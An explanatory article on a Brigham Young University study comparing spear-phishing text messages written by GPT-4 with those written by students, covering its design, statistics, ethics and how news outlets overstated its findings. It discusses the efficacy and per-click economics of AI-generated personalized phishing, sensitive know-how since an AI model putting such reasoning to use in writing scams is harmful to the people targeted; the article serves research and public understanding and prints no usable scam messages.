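# The Brigham Young University Study of AI-Written Phishing Messages

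## What BYU reported, and the background needed to read it

In September 2026, Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah, publicised a study of scam text messages. Researchers had collected messages written by GPT-4, an AI system that OpenAI released in 2023, and by BYU undergraduates. They then asked the intended victims, all volunteers, which messages they would fall for. Derek Hansen, a professor of cybersecurity, led the work with Jerson Francia, a PhD student. KSL published *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* on 20 September, and the Daily Herald published *Raising the alarm* the next day.

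Both Utah outlets reported that the AI messages fooled people more often than the human ones, 28% of the time against 21%. The paper they were covering, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* by Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024), reaches a more guarded conclusion. In the journal version of August 2026, the difference is statistically uncertain, and the study establishes neither that GPT-4 beat the students nor that the two were equally good. The percentages come from interviews in which 25 people read printed messages and marked the ones they would click, without receiving any texts or clicking any links.

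### Phishing, spear phishing and smishing

Phishing means using a message to trick someone into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away information. Most of it is generic. For example, a scammer writes one fake bank alert, sends it to a very large number of addresses and hopes some recipients have an account at that bank.

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, using facts about them such as their name, job title, home address or hobbies. Smishing is phishing by text message (the word blends "SMS" and "phishing"). Texts are short, and many companies send automated ones about deliveries or account problems, so a false alert can look ordinary. The BYU messages were both spear phishing and smishing, a combination that has been studied less than personalized phishing emails.

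A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4, is an AI system trained on a huge body of writing to produce text. A user can ask it in ordinary language for a letter, a summary or, as in this study, a scam message.

### Why spear phishing used to be rare

To write a targeted message, a scammer has to learn something about the victim and think of a pretext that fits. This takes time and has to be repeated for each victim. Francia and colleagues say this is why targeted messages were traditionally less common. In UVA Today's *Q&A* on AI and scams, Lana Swartz, a media studies professor at the University of Virginia, recalls that the most targeted attacks once took teams of researchers and were aimed at people like chief executives.

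Nobody seems to have a firm number for how rare spear phishing is. The BYU preprint cites the security company Proofpoint as saying that spear phishing made up 74% of phishing attacks in 2022. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, cite another company, Barracuda Networks, for a share of 0.1% of phishing emails. The two companies cannot have been counting the same thing. The count of emails is the relevant one for the question of labor, and by that count spear phishing is a tiny fraction of all phishing.

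BYU's data give a rough idea of how long the writing part of the job takes. Ninety-nine students had 15 minutes each and turned in 363 messages, or roughly four minutes a message. That time doesn't include research, because the researchers had already given the students the facts about each target.

Suppose that a personalized phishing message succeeds with probability *p*, that a success brings in *v* dollars on average, and that the message costs *c* dollars to prepare and send. It is worth sending only if *p* × *v* is larger than *c*. For illustration, if 1 in 100 messages succeeds and a success brings in $200 on average, the expected revenue is $2 a message. If each message takes half an hour of somebody's time, *c* is probably more than $2, and the scammer does better to send one generic text to many people or look for richer victims. If *c* is only a few cents, it is worth sending a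 personalized message to almost anybody.

A few cents per email is a realistic cost for personalization. Czybik and colleagues put it at about $0.03 in an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which software searched the web for information about each recipient and an LLM wrote the email.

At that price, AI-written phishing messages would add to the threat even if they were only as good as those people write, and might do so even if they were somewhat worse. Francia and colleagues make a similar argument in their discussion. If cheap requests to an LLM keep yielding messages of comparable quality, they argue, the scale of production is part of the threat even without evidence that any single message is superior. Hansen went further, telling KSL that the savings in time and effort make personalized messages "more effective and more common." Those savings explain why the messages would become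 more common, but showing that each message is more effective requires a comparison of how well the messages work, which the BYU experiment attempted.

The cost argument is harder to apply to the BYU study because it tested only the writing of phishing messages, not the gathering of personal details. The volunteers filled in a survey about their work, hobbies and recent social media posts, and the researchers gave the answers to both GPT-4 and the students. KSL reported that AI can also gather personal details more efficiently, which may well be true, but the evidence has to come from other research. For example, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* that their automated tool produced accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases.

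### From a classroom exercise to a news story

The students wrote their messages in class, for extra credit, during BYU's winter semester of 2023. That date is consistent with what Francia told the Daily Herald, that the project began about three years before the interview, when ChatGPT was new.

He posted the first version of *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) on 18 June 2024 as a preprint, a paper put online before a journal publishes it. A revised preprint followed on 19 March 2025. The *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* received the manuscript on 16 June 2026 and published it on 1 August, with seven authors listed. The publicity came in September, about three and a half years after the students handed in their work.

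In the preprint's abstract, the team wrote that people often perceived the AI messages "as more convincing than those authored by humans," although their statistical tests found no significant difference. They dropped that interpretation from the journal version, where they call the study a pilot and say it does not settle which source was better. The comparison in both versions rests on the same 25 people and the same two percentages. The September headlines are closer to the preprint's abstract than to the journal paper that prompted them.

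### What the age of the model implies

By September 2026 GPT-4 was several model generations old. Francia told KSL that the research shows "how sophisticated the current state of AI is," but the study tested a system from 2023. No one can repeat the original run exactly, because the team recorded the model only as "gpt-4", a label that can cover successive versions.

There is some evidence that newer models write more effective phishing messages, so the study may understate the danger. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes an early experiment with GPT-4 on 112 participants. Emails written by GPT-4 alone drew clicks from 37% of recipients, compared with 74% for emails that people wrote by hand using a set of expert design rules. In the later experiment by Heiding and colleagues, with 101 participants, fully automated AI emails and emails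 from human experts both reached 54%. SecurityWeek reported a similar trend at Hoxhunt, a security company whose AI messages were 31% less effective than human ones in 2023, 10% less effective in 2024 and 24% more effective by March 2025.

These comparisons are loose. The two academic experiments had different participants and emails, and the later one used a tool that also profiled its targets. Hoxhunt reported its own numbers and has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, all three results agree in direction, and it would be surprising if a 2026 model wrote worse scam texts than GPT-4 did, provided it wrote them at all.

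If the evidence for the headline claim that GPT-4 outdid the students is weak, a better model in 2026 does not strengthen it, because that model's results would be evidence about a different comparison. The choice of human opponent also seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-4 lost heavily to experts in the early email experiment but came out nominally ahead of students who had 15 minutes to write up to four messages. Neither result shows how AI compares with humans in general, in 2023 or any other year.

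The study's firmer lesson is about the minimum that scammers can get from AI. Given a simple request, a 2023 model wrote personalized texts that volunteers judged roughly on a par with the students', as far as a sample of 25 can show. Scammers today have tools at least that capable, and very likely better ones.

### Saying you would click, and clicking

In an interview, each volunteer ranked 12 messages, each on a separate sheet of paper, from the one they were most likely to click to the one they were least likely to click. They then marked the point in the ranking above which they would have clicked. The intended-click rate is the share of messages above that mark, and the 28% and 21% are both intended-click rates. Both news reports used the word "fooled," although these rates measure what volunteers said they would click, and the Daily Herald incorrectly wrote that students "sent messages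 to the participants."

An observed click rate, by contrast, is the share of people who received a message and clicked a link in it. Heiding et al. and Czybik et al. measured this rate using email.

The intended rate could be lower or higher than the real click rate. A message on paper shows no sender's number, has no working link, and doesn't interrupt people while they are busy. Volunteers with time to study it may spot a flaw they would have missed on a phone, which would make the intended rate too low. But many people delete texts from unknown numbers before finishing them, so the rate could also be too high because the same volunteers might never have reached the link. Francia and colleagues did not test whether the marks predict real clicking, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates of what would happen outside the interview room.

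The comparison between the two sources is more reliable than either percentage alone, because every volunteer judged both kinds of message under the same conditions. But it assumes that printing the messages on paper affected both kinds equally. That may not be true, because the GPT-4 messages were about 40% longer on average, and people might judge a long text differently on a small screen than on a printed sheet.

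The main reason to accept such a measure is consent. To record real clicks on personalized scams, researchers have to deceive people using facts about their own lives. The BYU volunteers had agreed to evaluate messages about themselves. They could also explain afterwards what had made them trust one message and distrust another. Such explanations are hard to get after a single live click.

### Confidence intervals and odds ratios

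Researchers run an experiment on a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different numbers. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Statisticians usually report a 95% interval, which is calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment.

The width of the interval matters here. Suppose that one kind of message beats another by 7 percentage points. If the interval runs from 5 to 9, the lead is real for practical purposes and only its size is in doubt. If the interval runs from below zero to the middle teens, the first kind may be far ahead, level or slightly behind. BYU's result looks like the second case. The team could not call the two sources equal because such an interval includes differences large enough to matter to a scammer, as well as zero.

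The interval is wide because only 25 people took part. Each judged 12 messages, making 300 judgments in total, but judgments from the same person are not independent. A trusting person puts most of the messages above the mark and a wary person hardly any, so another judgment from the same person adds less information than a first judgment from someone new.

The other common measure in this literature is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If people click 25 of 100 messages of one kind, the odds of a click are 25 to 75, or about 0.33. If they click 20 of 100 messages of another kind, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 1.33. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so a confidence interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference.

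Researchers like odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly. But they are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. In the example above, 25% is 1.25 times 20%, while the odds ratio is 1.33. The gap grows as the event becomes more common. If 60% of people click one kind of message and 40% click another, the first is 1.5 times as likely to be clicked, but the odds ratio is 2.25. Describing that as "2.25 times as likely" makes the figure 50% too high.

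## How the BYU experiment was designed

The BYU team devised its own method for comparing the two kinds of message and named it TRAPD, the Threshold Ranking Approach for Personalized Deception. It has five steps:

1. Recruit people, called targets, who agree to share personal information with would-be attackers.
2. Have the attackers, human or AI, write deceptive messages for each target.
3. Have each target rank the messages written for them and mark the point above which they would fall for one.
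4. Ask the targets to explain their rankings.
5. Optionally, have the targets label the messages, for example as written by an AI or by a person, and explain the labels.

At BYU, the last three steps took place in a single interview, about a month after the targets had filled in a sign-up survey.

### Recruiting the targets

The researchers recruited volunteers by approaching people they knew and advertising with printed flyers and online banners. In the survey, volunteers gave their consent and provided details of their work, hobbies and social media posts. They also gave their gender, age group and where they lived, and rated their own technical ability.

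Forty-one people signed up. The team invited all of them to an interview and, after several requests, 25 came. Thirteen were men and 12 were women. Nine were 25 or younger, ten were between 26 and 40, and six were older. They included a librarian, a software engineer and a sales agent. Fifteen of the 25 had ties to the university, although only eight were students.

The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, so it's a poor basis for estimating how often the general public would fall for such texts. The 16 people who never came back make this worse, since people who ignore repeated requests from researchers may also ignore texts from strangers. If so, some of the people hardest to fool dropped out before the interviews. That would raise the intended-click rates for both sources, but there is no obvious reason why it would raise one more than the other.

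The team could not practically replace the missing targets, because the students had written their messages for those 41 people and a newcomer would have had nothing to rank. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* notes that enlarging the sample would have meant redoing almost the whole study. This helps explain why the journal version, two years after the first preprint, is still based on 25 people.

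### Writing the messages

Each target was to get 12 messages, six written by students and six by GPT-4. Each set of six had two messages about the target's job, two about a hobby and two about the social media post. For 41 targets, that came to 492 messages.

The 99 students who wrote the messages were undergraduates in a cybersecurity program. Each had 15 minutes to write up to four messages from facts about a target, whose name the researchers had changed. After each message, the students rated how confident they were that it would work. The total was 363 messages in the journal version and 297 in the first preprint. With 41 targets and three topics, there were 123 slots to fill, so the students wrote about three candidates for each.

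The researchers discarded entries that were not phishing messages and kept 246, exactly two for each of the 123 slots. Some of the 117 rejected messages were probably usable but surplus, so the share kept is not a reliable pass rate.

For the AI messages, a script sent GPT-4 the same short instruction that the students had received for each target and topic. The model's answers vary from one request to the next, so the team collected three for each instruction and drew two at random. Nobody picked the best answers or asked the model to improve them.

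| | Student messages | GPT-4 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates written for 41 targets | 363 | 369 |
| Kept | 246 | 246 |
| Judged by the 25 targets who returned | 150 | 150 |
| Average length in characters | 238 | 338 |
| Links | Mostly placeholders, which the researchers filled in | Almost always an invented web address |

The links are a weak point in the comparison. Of the student authors, 71% left a placeholder where the web address should go, while only one GPT-4 message had one. The researchers replaced the placeholders with a generic shortened address. Ten of the 25 targets later expressed concern about shortened links, so any advantage for GPT-4 may come partly from the addresses. The students could easily have invented addresses if told to. The team suggests that future studies either use the same link in every message or require human authors to write a full one.

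The way the team chose among the student messages may have favored the students. In the first preprint, the researchers wrote that they picked two at random wherever a slot had more than two valid messages. But in a discussion of the study's limitations, they wrote that cybersecurity professors had reviewed the messages and that the two most convincing of every three went forward. These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, the professors screened out the less convincing student messages but did not do the same for GPT-4's. It is unclear whether this advantage would have outweighed the handicap of the shortened links.

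### The interview, in order

The targets saw each message printed inside the outline of a phone. The researchers had planned to use 16 messages per person but cut the number to 12 after a pilot test. Sorting 12 took most people 10 to 15 minutes, and the team advises against using more.

The targets ranked the sheets, then placed a marker at their click threshold. The interviewer asked what made the top messages convincing and what was wrong with the bottom ones, and encouraged the targets to point to particular sheets. The interviewer only then told them that "one or more of the messages were created by an AI." The targets put a second kind of marker on the messages they thought the AI had written and explained their choices. They could then ask for the answers.

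The ranking is relative, so someone who finds all 12 messages absurd still has to put one of them first. The 12 places average 6.5 and each source fills six of them, so if GPT-4's messages have an average place of 6 for some target, the students' messages must average 7. The ranking doesn't show whether a person is trusting or wary, because everyone assigns the same 12 places. The click threshold captures that difference, and the intended-click rate is based only on the threshold.

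The targets ranked the messages before anyone mentioned AI, so knowing about it could not affect the ranking. If they had known, some might have looked for machine-written messages and ranked the ones they suspected lower. The ranking would then have reflected their feelings about AI as well as how convincing the messages were.

The ranking could have influenced the labels. Before labeling the messages, the targets had ranked them all and explained aloud what was wrong with the worst ones. One target hoped the worse messages would turn out to be the AI's, and anyone with a similar hunch could have based the labels on the ranking. The targets had also been told that some of the messages were AI-written, though not that half were. People get no such notice with real text messages. The labels therefore measure how well people can identify a message's source when prompted, after a careful reading,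 and not whether they would notice AI writing unprompted.

The team was right to put the ranking before the labeling, since the main question was which messages were more convincing. Labeling first would have given cleaner labels but made the ranking unreliable. A larger study could have tried both orders on different groups, but that was hardly practical with 25 people.

The interviewers also did not explicitly say that the messages were phishing when they handed over the sheets. But the targets had signed up to give feedback on spear phishing messages written for them, and most of them probably remembered this. Someone who knows that every message is fake has to imagine what they would have done if they hadn't known. They may also be reluctant to look gullible, a tendency that researchers call social desirability bias.

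The team responds with two observations. Four-fifths of the targets said they would click on at least one message, so embarrassment did not stop most people from admitting to something. Also, those who had called themselves good at spotting phishing in the earlier survey said they would fall for fewer messages. This second observation is weaker than it looks, because people who think they are hard to fool are likely to say so both times, whether or not it is true.

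### Whom "human" stands for

In the journal version, the researchers describe the human writers as "time-constrained novice student authors." KSL's report uses only the term "human-authored" and doesn't mention students or a time limit. The Daily Herald mentioned the students but said they worked with both human prompts and GPT-4. In fact, the students wrote one set of messages and a script collected the other.

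The students were studying cybersecurity and had some training in how spear phishing works, but they had not learned the design rules that experts used to write the most successful emails in the early GPT-4 email experiment. They had little at stake beyond extra credit, wrote in a hurry, and never found out how well their messages worked. A professional scammer, by contrast, earns money when a message works, sees which versions draw clicks, and can spend an afternoon on a valuable victim.

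The students may have had an advantage over an outside attacker. Most of the targets worked or studied at the students' own university, so the students would have known the names of its offices and the kinds of messages they send. GPT-4 had only the facts in the instruction and whatever it had learned about the university in training.

The study also compared one model with a whole class, so the human result is an average over many writers, some of whom were surely much better than others. A criminal group with a good writer would not use an average one. Even a clear win for GPT-4 over the class would therefore not show that it could beat the best few students, let alone a professional.

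GPT-4 was also far from its best, since the team gave it an instruction they call very simple and open to improvement. The experiment therefore compares two low-effort ways of producing a personalized text. This is a sensible way to test whether a scammer can replace hurried, lightly trained writers with software, the question that matters most for the cost of mass spear phishing. But it has little bearing on attacks against executives or government officials, where attackers can put in much more work.

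### Consent in place of live delivery

BYU's institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent. The targets knew that the researchers would use their personal details to write scams. The researchers withheld only the fact that an AI had written some of the scams.

Researchers who deliver phishing messages usually have to withhold far more from participants. In Heiding and colleagues' email experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), people signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails were phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks. For *Users really do respond to smishing* (2022), an experiment with real text messages, the researchers advertised a study of how well texts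 convey information and revealed its true purpose in a message at the end. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training inside a company, the researchers obtained a waiver of informed consent and did not tell employees about the study in advance. They reasoned that people who know they are being watched, or who have been warned about deception, will change their behavior.

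That argument is also the main objection to TRAPD, whose targets knew both things. But deception needs a justification, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) proposes as one condition that researchers respect the people involved as much as the study's goals reasonably allow. It also recommends controlled laboratory experiments, where feasible, to avoid deceiving people. By this standard, BYU's choice is easy to defend for comparing two sets of messages, but it would be harder to defend for estimating how many people click in daily life.

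The BYU team faced the same choice in a follow-up study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), which tested emails that mention a real coworker and a shared project. Delivering them would have meant sending highly personalized, deceptive emails into real workplaces, where they could have affected colleagues who had not consented. The team instead used an online survey, with a consent page that described the messages as simulated and written by AI.

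Apart from consent, TRAPD's main strength is that it compares how the same person responds to messages from different sources. A better result for GPT-4 could not be due to its messages happening to go to more trusting people or being about work more often. Using two messages per combination also gives some protection against one unusually weak message. Most live experiments send each person only one or a few messages, so researchers need many more participants to average out the differences between people.

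The drawback of the printed sheets is that they lack the context of a real phone. The team deliberately left out the sender's number to isolate the content, and argued that this was unlikely to affect the messages' relative ranking. That is plausible but not certain. Omitting the number helps a text that claims to come from a neighbor or a boss, because an unknown number on a real phone could reveal that the text is fake. It helps a fake delivery alert less, since real alerts also often come from unfamiliar numbers. If GPT-4 and the students impersonated different kinds of senders, the printed sheets could have favored one side.

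The method is also new. The researchers have not shown whether its answers match real clicking, or formally tested its reliability, meaning whether a target would give much the same answers on another day. The answers could in principle be checked against real behavior. Francia and colleagues cite the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, a laboratory task whose developers compared its suspicion ratings with the outcomes of emails in the field.

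### What outsiders can check

The study would be hard to repeat because of both the model and the data. The team produced the AI messages at the same time as the class exercise in early 2023, which suggests they used an early version of GPT-4, but the general label in their records does not identify which one.

Incomplete records of this kind are common. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited more than 18,000 papers that evaluate LLMs and found that only 18.4% of those they could examine in full stated when the evaluation took place. They also estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. BYU's paper is more specific than many, since it names GPT-4 throughout its conclusions, but its title still contrasts "AI" with "human," and both terms are much broader than what the team tested.

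The researchers have released the targets' choices with identifying details removed, the analysis code, and an instruction template filled with fictional values. They have not released the messages, interview materials or original survey answers, and will not supply them on request, because these contain details about identifiable people. They also withheld anything that would help someone automate phishing attacks.

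These restrictions are reasonable, but they limit which criticisms outsiders can follow up. Outsiders can rerun the statistics to check the results, but they can't read the 300 messages to judge the quality of the students' work, or show the messages to new readers with the links made uniform.

### Why the study cannot measure the effect of personalization

The experiment could not show whether personalization made the messages more convincing, because both GPT-4 and the students wrote from personal facts and no target received a generic message for comparison. Yet the headline finding is about personalized scams, and the Daily Herald reported that the "highly personalized" messages were the most convincing. To measure what personalization adds, the researchers would have needed to mix in a third set of texts, written without any facts about the target, and compare them with personalized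 texts from the same source.

Comparing the three topics doesn't fill this gap. Messages about someone's job and their hobby are both personalized, so a difference between them shows which kind of detail works better, but not whether details help at all. The topic itself may also explain some of the difference, because people are used to acting on messages about work.

In a follow-up study, Francia and colleagues had a later model, GPT-4o, write eight emails for each of 180 working adults in the United States, two at each of four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace. The next added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest added a coworker and a shared project. This was possible because the study dropped the human writers, so the survey software could request the emails while the participant was still online. Without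 human writers, however, the study could not compare AI with people.

Even in the follow-up, the least personalized email named the recipient's employer. The follow-up can show the effect of adding more workplace detail, but not how the simplest personalized email compares with a generic one.

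## Whether the AI messages were more convincing, and how the result was reported

The 25 targets said they would click on 42 of the 150 GPT-4 messages and 32 of the 150 student messages. The 28% and 21% in the news reports come from these counts.

### The size of the gap

| | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Messages judged | 150 | 150 |
| Above the click threshold | 42 | 32 |
| Below the click threshold | 108 | 118 |
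| Intended-click rate | 28.0% | 21.3% |
| Odds of an intended click | 0.389 | 0.271 |
| Average place in the ranking (1 is most convincing) | 6.41 | 6.59 |

The two rates differ by 6.7 percentage points. The odds of an intended click are 42/108, or 0.389, for GPT-4 and 32/118, or 0.271, for the students. The odds ratio is therefore 1.43.

Targets were 31% more likely to choose a GPT-4 message (a rate ratio of 1.31). In a preprint, the BYU team misread the odds ratio as a 43% increase in the likelihood of a click.

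The targets placed 74 messages above the threshold, about three per person, and GPT-4 wrote ten more of these than the students did. If the targets had chosen five student messages in place of five GPT-4 messages, each source would have had 37.

In the journal version of *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points in favor of the students to 16.3 points in favor of GPT-4. The data lean towards GPT-4, but the interval also includes no difference and a small advantage for the students.

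The paper also gives a p-value of 0.147. If the two sources were equally convincing and the team repeated the experiment many times, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5%.

A p-value of 0.147 means that if the sources were equal, there would be a 14.7% chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as a 14.7% chance that the sources are equal, but the calculation assumes that they are, so it can't measure how likely that is.

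### Adjusting for repeated judgments

Because the 300 judgments came from only 25 people, the team had to allow for two effects that pull in opposite directions.

The first concerns how trusting people are. If half the targets would click on five of the six messages from each source and the other half on none, both percentages would depend heavily on how many trusting people happened to come to the interviews, but the gap between the sources would be zero for every person. The gap is therefore more certain than the percentages.

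Differences in taste have the opposite effect. Someone who likes GPT-4's style may choose most of its messages, and someone who finds it irritating may choose none. Six judgments by one person then mostly repeat the same preference, so they give less information about the gap than six judgments by different people.

Adjusting for repeated judgments made little difference in this study. The preprint's ordinary logistic regression gave a p-value of 0.182, which is also what the raw counts give if all 300 judgments are independent. The journal version, which makes the adjustment, gives 0.147. The preprint also describes a model that allowed for differences between people. In that model, the targets differed from one another more than the two sources did, so who received a message apparently mattered more than whether GPT-4 or a student had written it.

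The team had not preregistered, or put on record beforehand, which comparison it would treat as the main one. This would be a bigger worry if the team had built the paper around one significant result out of several analyses, but no comparison between GPT-4 and the students was significant. The choice of measure still affects how large GPT-4's lead looks, because the click rates show a clearer lead than the rankings do.

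### The rankings and the count by person

GPT-4's messages had an average rank of 6.41 out of 12, and the students' messages averaged 6.59. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.665, so if the two sources were equally convincing, a difference at least this large would occur about two times in three.

The rankings can be almost level while the click rates are almost seven points apart because the click rate depends only on whether each message falls above or below the target's threshold for clicking. Suppose a target would click on their top three messages, and a GPT-4 message in fourth place swaps with a student message in third. Each message moves only one place, but GPT-4 gains an intended click and the students lose one. Five such swaps could turn a 37–37 tie into the actual 42–32 result while changing each source's average place by only about 0.03.

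The click rate also gives more weight to trusting people, because a target who would click on eight messages has eight times as much influence on the total as one who would click on a single message. Counting by person removes this imbalance. Twelve of the 25 targets favored GPT-4, seven favored the students, and six were tied. Leaving out the ties, 12 of 19 favored GPT-4. A fair coin tossed 19 times gives a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time.

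The click rates, the rankings and the count by person all lean towards GPT-4, but they don't confirm one another as three separate studies would, because they all summarize the same 25 interviews. If the interviewees happened to like GPT-4's messages more than most people do, all three measures would lean towards GPT-4.

### What happens when length is taken into account

When the researchers accounted for the topic and length of the messages, the odds ratio fell from 1.43 to 1.16. If the students' rate is 21.3%, an odds ratio of 1.16 implies a rate of about 24% for GPT-4, so the gap would be less than three percentage points.

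Differences in topic can't explain much of that fall, because every target saw two messages on each topic from each source. Length probably explains most of it, because GPT-4's messages were about 40% longer and longer messages seem to have done somewhat better in this sample.

The unadjusted odds ratio, 1.43, is the relevant one for a scammer who replaces a student with GPT-4. The scammer gets the longer messages along with everything else about GPT-4's writing, and has no reason to care which feature makes them convincing. The odds ratio adjusted for length is more useful for asking whether GPT-4 has a persuasive skill that the students lacked, or whether the students could have done about as well by writing another sentence or two. Neither figure is precise, and source and length are so closely correlated in these data that a study of 25 people can't do much to separate their effects.

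### Why "no reliable difference" does not mean "equally good"

The BYU team writes that its comparison establishes "neither superiority nor equivalence." Similarly, getting six heads in ten tosses doesn't show whether a coin is fair, since a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time would both often give that result.

To show that two sources are equally good for practical purposes, researchers first decide how large a difference they would ignore, such as five percentage points. They then have to show that the whole confidence interval lies between five points in favor of one source and five points in favor of the other. BYU's interval would fail this test because it extends to 16.3 points in favor of GPT-4. If the students' true rate were 21.3%, a lead of that size would put GPT-4 at almost 38%, which is too large a difference to ignore.

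The study can't rule out that GPT-4 was much better than the students, so it would be a mistake to correct the headlines by saying that AI and humans performed the same. Judging by the width of the interval, even if GPT-4's true lead were 6.7 points, a fairly large advantage, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about three times in ten.

The researchers estimate that they would need about 100 targets to detect a difference like the one they observed, and about 165 to detect a difference of five points. The required sample grows quickly as the difference gets smaller because halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many people. With 100 targets and the same 6.7-point gap, the interval would run from roughly 2 to 11.5 points, which excludes zero.

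A study of that size would have been hard to recruit for. At the same return rate, the team would have needed about 164 volunteers to end up with 100 targets, and at the same rate of writing, about 400 student authors. For 165 targets, it would have needed about 270 volunteers and 650 students. Few cybersecurity programs have that many undergraduates.

In a preprint, the team wrote that a larger sample would likely have produced significant results in some areas. For the comparison with the students, this assumes that the gap is real and would have stayed about the same size. More targets would have made the estimate more precise, but they might equally have shown that GPT-4's true lead was one point or nothing.

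### Why cost matters even without a winner

Francia and colleagues' argument about cost could hold even if GPT-4's messages were no more convincing than the human-written ones. But they assume that the two are comparable in quality, which the study didn't establish.

The cost argument, however, only requires that GPT-4's messages aren't much worse than the students', and the data support this better than they support equality or superiority. At the end of the interval least favorable to GPT-4, its rate is 2.9 points below the students'. If the students' rate is 21.3%, GPT-4's would then be 18.4%, or about 86% as many intended clicks.

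If a scammer paid a writer $15 an hour, and the writer took four minutes per message, as the students did on average, each message would cost $1. At a rate of 21.3%, that is about $4.70 per intended click. Czybik and colleagues' figure for AI is $0.03 per email, which covers web searches as well as writing. At the pessimistic rate of 18.4%, that is about 16 cents per intended click, or nearly 30 times cheaper. Even if the writer earned only $1.50 an hour, the AI would be almost three times cheaper.

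These sums are only an illustration. The $0.03 comes from an experiment with emails and a different system, and real people probably don't click at the rates that volunteers gave in an interview. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rates. If both were ten times lower, the ratio between the two costs per click would be the same. GPT-4's messages would have to get far fewer clicks than the students' before they cost more per click.

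A more serious problem is that the interval doesn't account for any flaws in the comparison itself. If the shortened links reduced clicks on the students' messages, a fairer test might have put GPT-4 more than 2.9 points behind.

### How the claims changed between 2024 and 2026

The team's conclusions became more cautious between the first preprint and the journal paper, mostly at the last step.

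Both preprints claimed in the abstract that people often found the AI messages more convincing, and concluded that there was "a high likelihood (80%) that AI outperforms humans."

The team added a limitations section to the 2025 revision, conceding that the small sample reduced the study's statistical power and that students may not write as well as professional scammers. But it also added a sentence to the conclusion about AI's ability to "replicate or even surpass humans." The preprints also contain some careless errors. The number of targets is 24, 25 or 28, depending on the passage.

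The journal version omits both the abstract's claim and the 80% figure. The team reports the difference and its interval in percentage points, adds estimates of the sample sizes needed, and advises defenders to assume that people can produce convincing personalized phishing with or without AI. Peer review probably contributed to these changes, since the acknowledgments mention responses to reviewers.

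The 80% came from a Bayesian analysis, in which researchers start with a prior, a description of how plausible they consider each possible answer before seeing the data. They then use the data to update it, and the result is called the posterior. The BYU team used a horseshoe prior, which puts most of the weight on little or no difference between the sources but leaves some room for a large one.

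Because 25 people provide only weak evidence, the prior noticeably lowered the estimated odds ratio, from 1.43 in the raw data to an average of 1.22 in the posterior. The posterior probability that GPT-4 was better by any amount (an odds ratio above 1) was 80.3%, and the probability that the students were better was 19.7%.

The 80.3% includes any advantage, however small. An odds ratio of 1.01 counts as much as an odds ratio of 2, although an advantage as small as 1.01 would make no practical difference to a scammer. The team put the probability of an odds ratio above 1.5 at only 19.9%, which leaves about 60% for an odds ratio between 1 and 1.5. The 80.3% also depends on the prior. If the team had started by treating all odds ratios as equally plausible, the same data would have given a probability of about 91%.

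The 80.3% is a reasonable summary of what someone with that prior should believe after seeing the data, and the cautious prior was sensible. The team's wording was less careful. "A high likelihood that AI outperforms humans" omits that the humans were students and that most of the probability was on small differences.

### How the public statements compare with the data

The journal paper received coverage before the September reports. According to *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*, a blog post by the email security company Paubox, a report appeared on 7 August, within a week of publication. Paubox mentioned that the human authors were undergraduates and that they had a 15-minute limit. In September, KSL left out both details, along with the number of targets and the uncertainty of the result.

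The claim that AI messages "fooled people" 28% of the time is based on what the targets said they would do, so no one was fooled in the ordinary sense. The Daily Herald attributed the 28% and 21% figures to BYU, so the word "fooled" may also have come from the university.

The phrase is also easy to misread. The 28% is a share of messages, not the share of targets who would have fallen for a scam. Of the 25 targets, 20 (80%) said they would click on at least one of their 12 messages, but that figure combines student and AI messages, so it doesn't show which were more convincing.

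KSL reported that "in 80% of cases, AI matched or outperformed humans" in getting a click, and the Daily Herald attributed a similar statement to Francia. The journal paper contains no such result.

The 80% figure probably comes from the Bayesian estimate. In a preprint, the team described that estimate as an 80% probability that GPT-4 was "at least as good at or better than humans," which is close to "matched or outperformed." This is an inference from the wording, and the figure may have come from somewhere else. If the inference is right, somebody reported a degree of belief as a share of cases.

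How sure someone is that one option works better on average is different from the share of people it works better for. A doctor who is 80% sure that one drug works better on average than another could be right even if it works better for only 51% of patients.

The journal paper's closest figure to a share of cases is its count by target. GPT-4 matched or beat the students for 18 of the 25 targets, or 72%. That is close to 80%, but counting ties in GPT-4's favor makes the result look stronger than it is. Counted the same way, the students matched or beat GPT-4 for 13 of the 25 targets, or 52%.

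Five of the six ties also presumably come from the five targets who put no messages above the threshold, meaning they would not have clicked on anything. It would be strange to say that AI "matched" humans "in generating a click" when neither generated one. Among the 20 people who would have clicked on something, GPT-4 did at least as well as the students for 13, or 65%.

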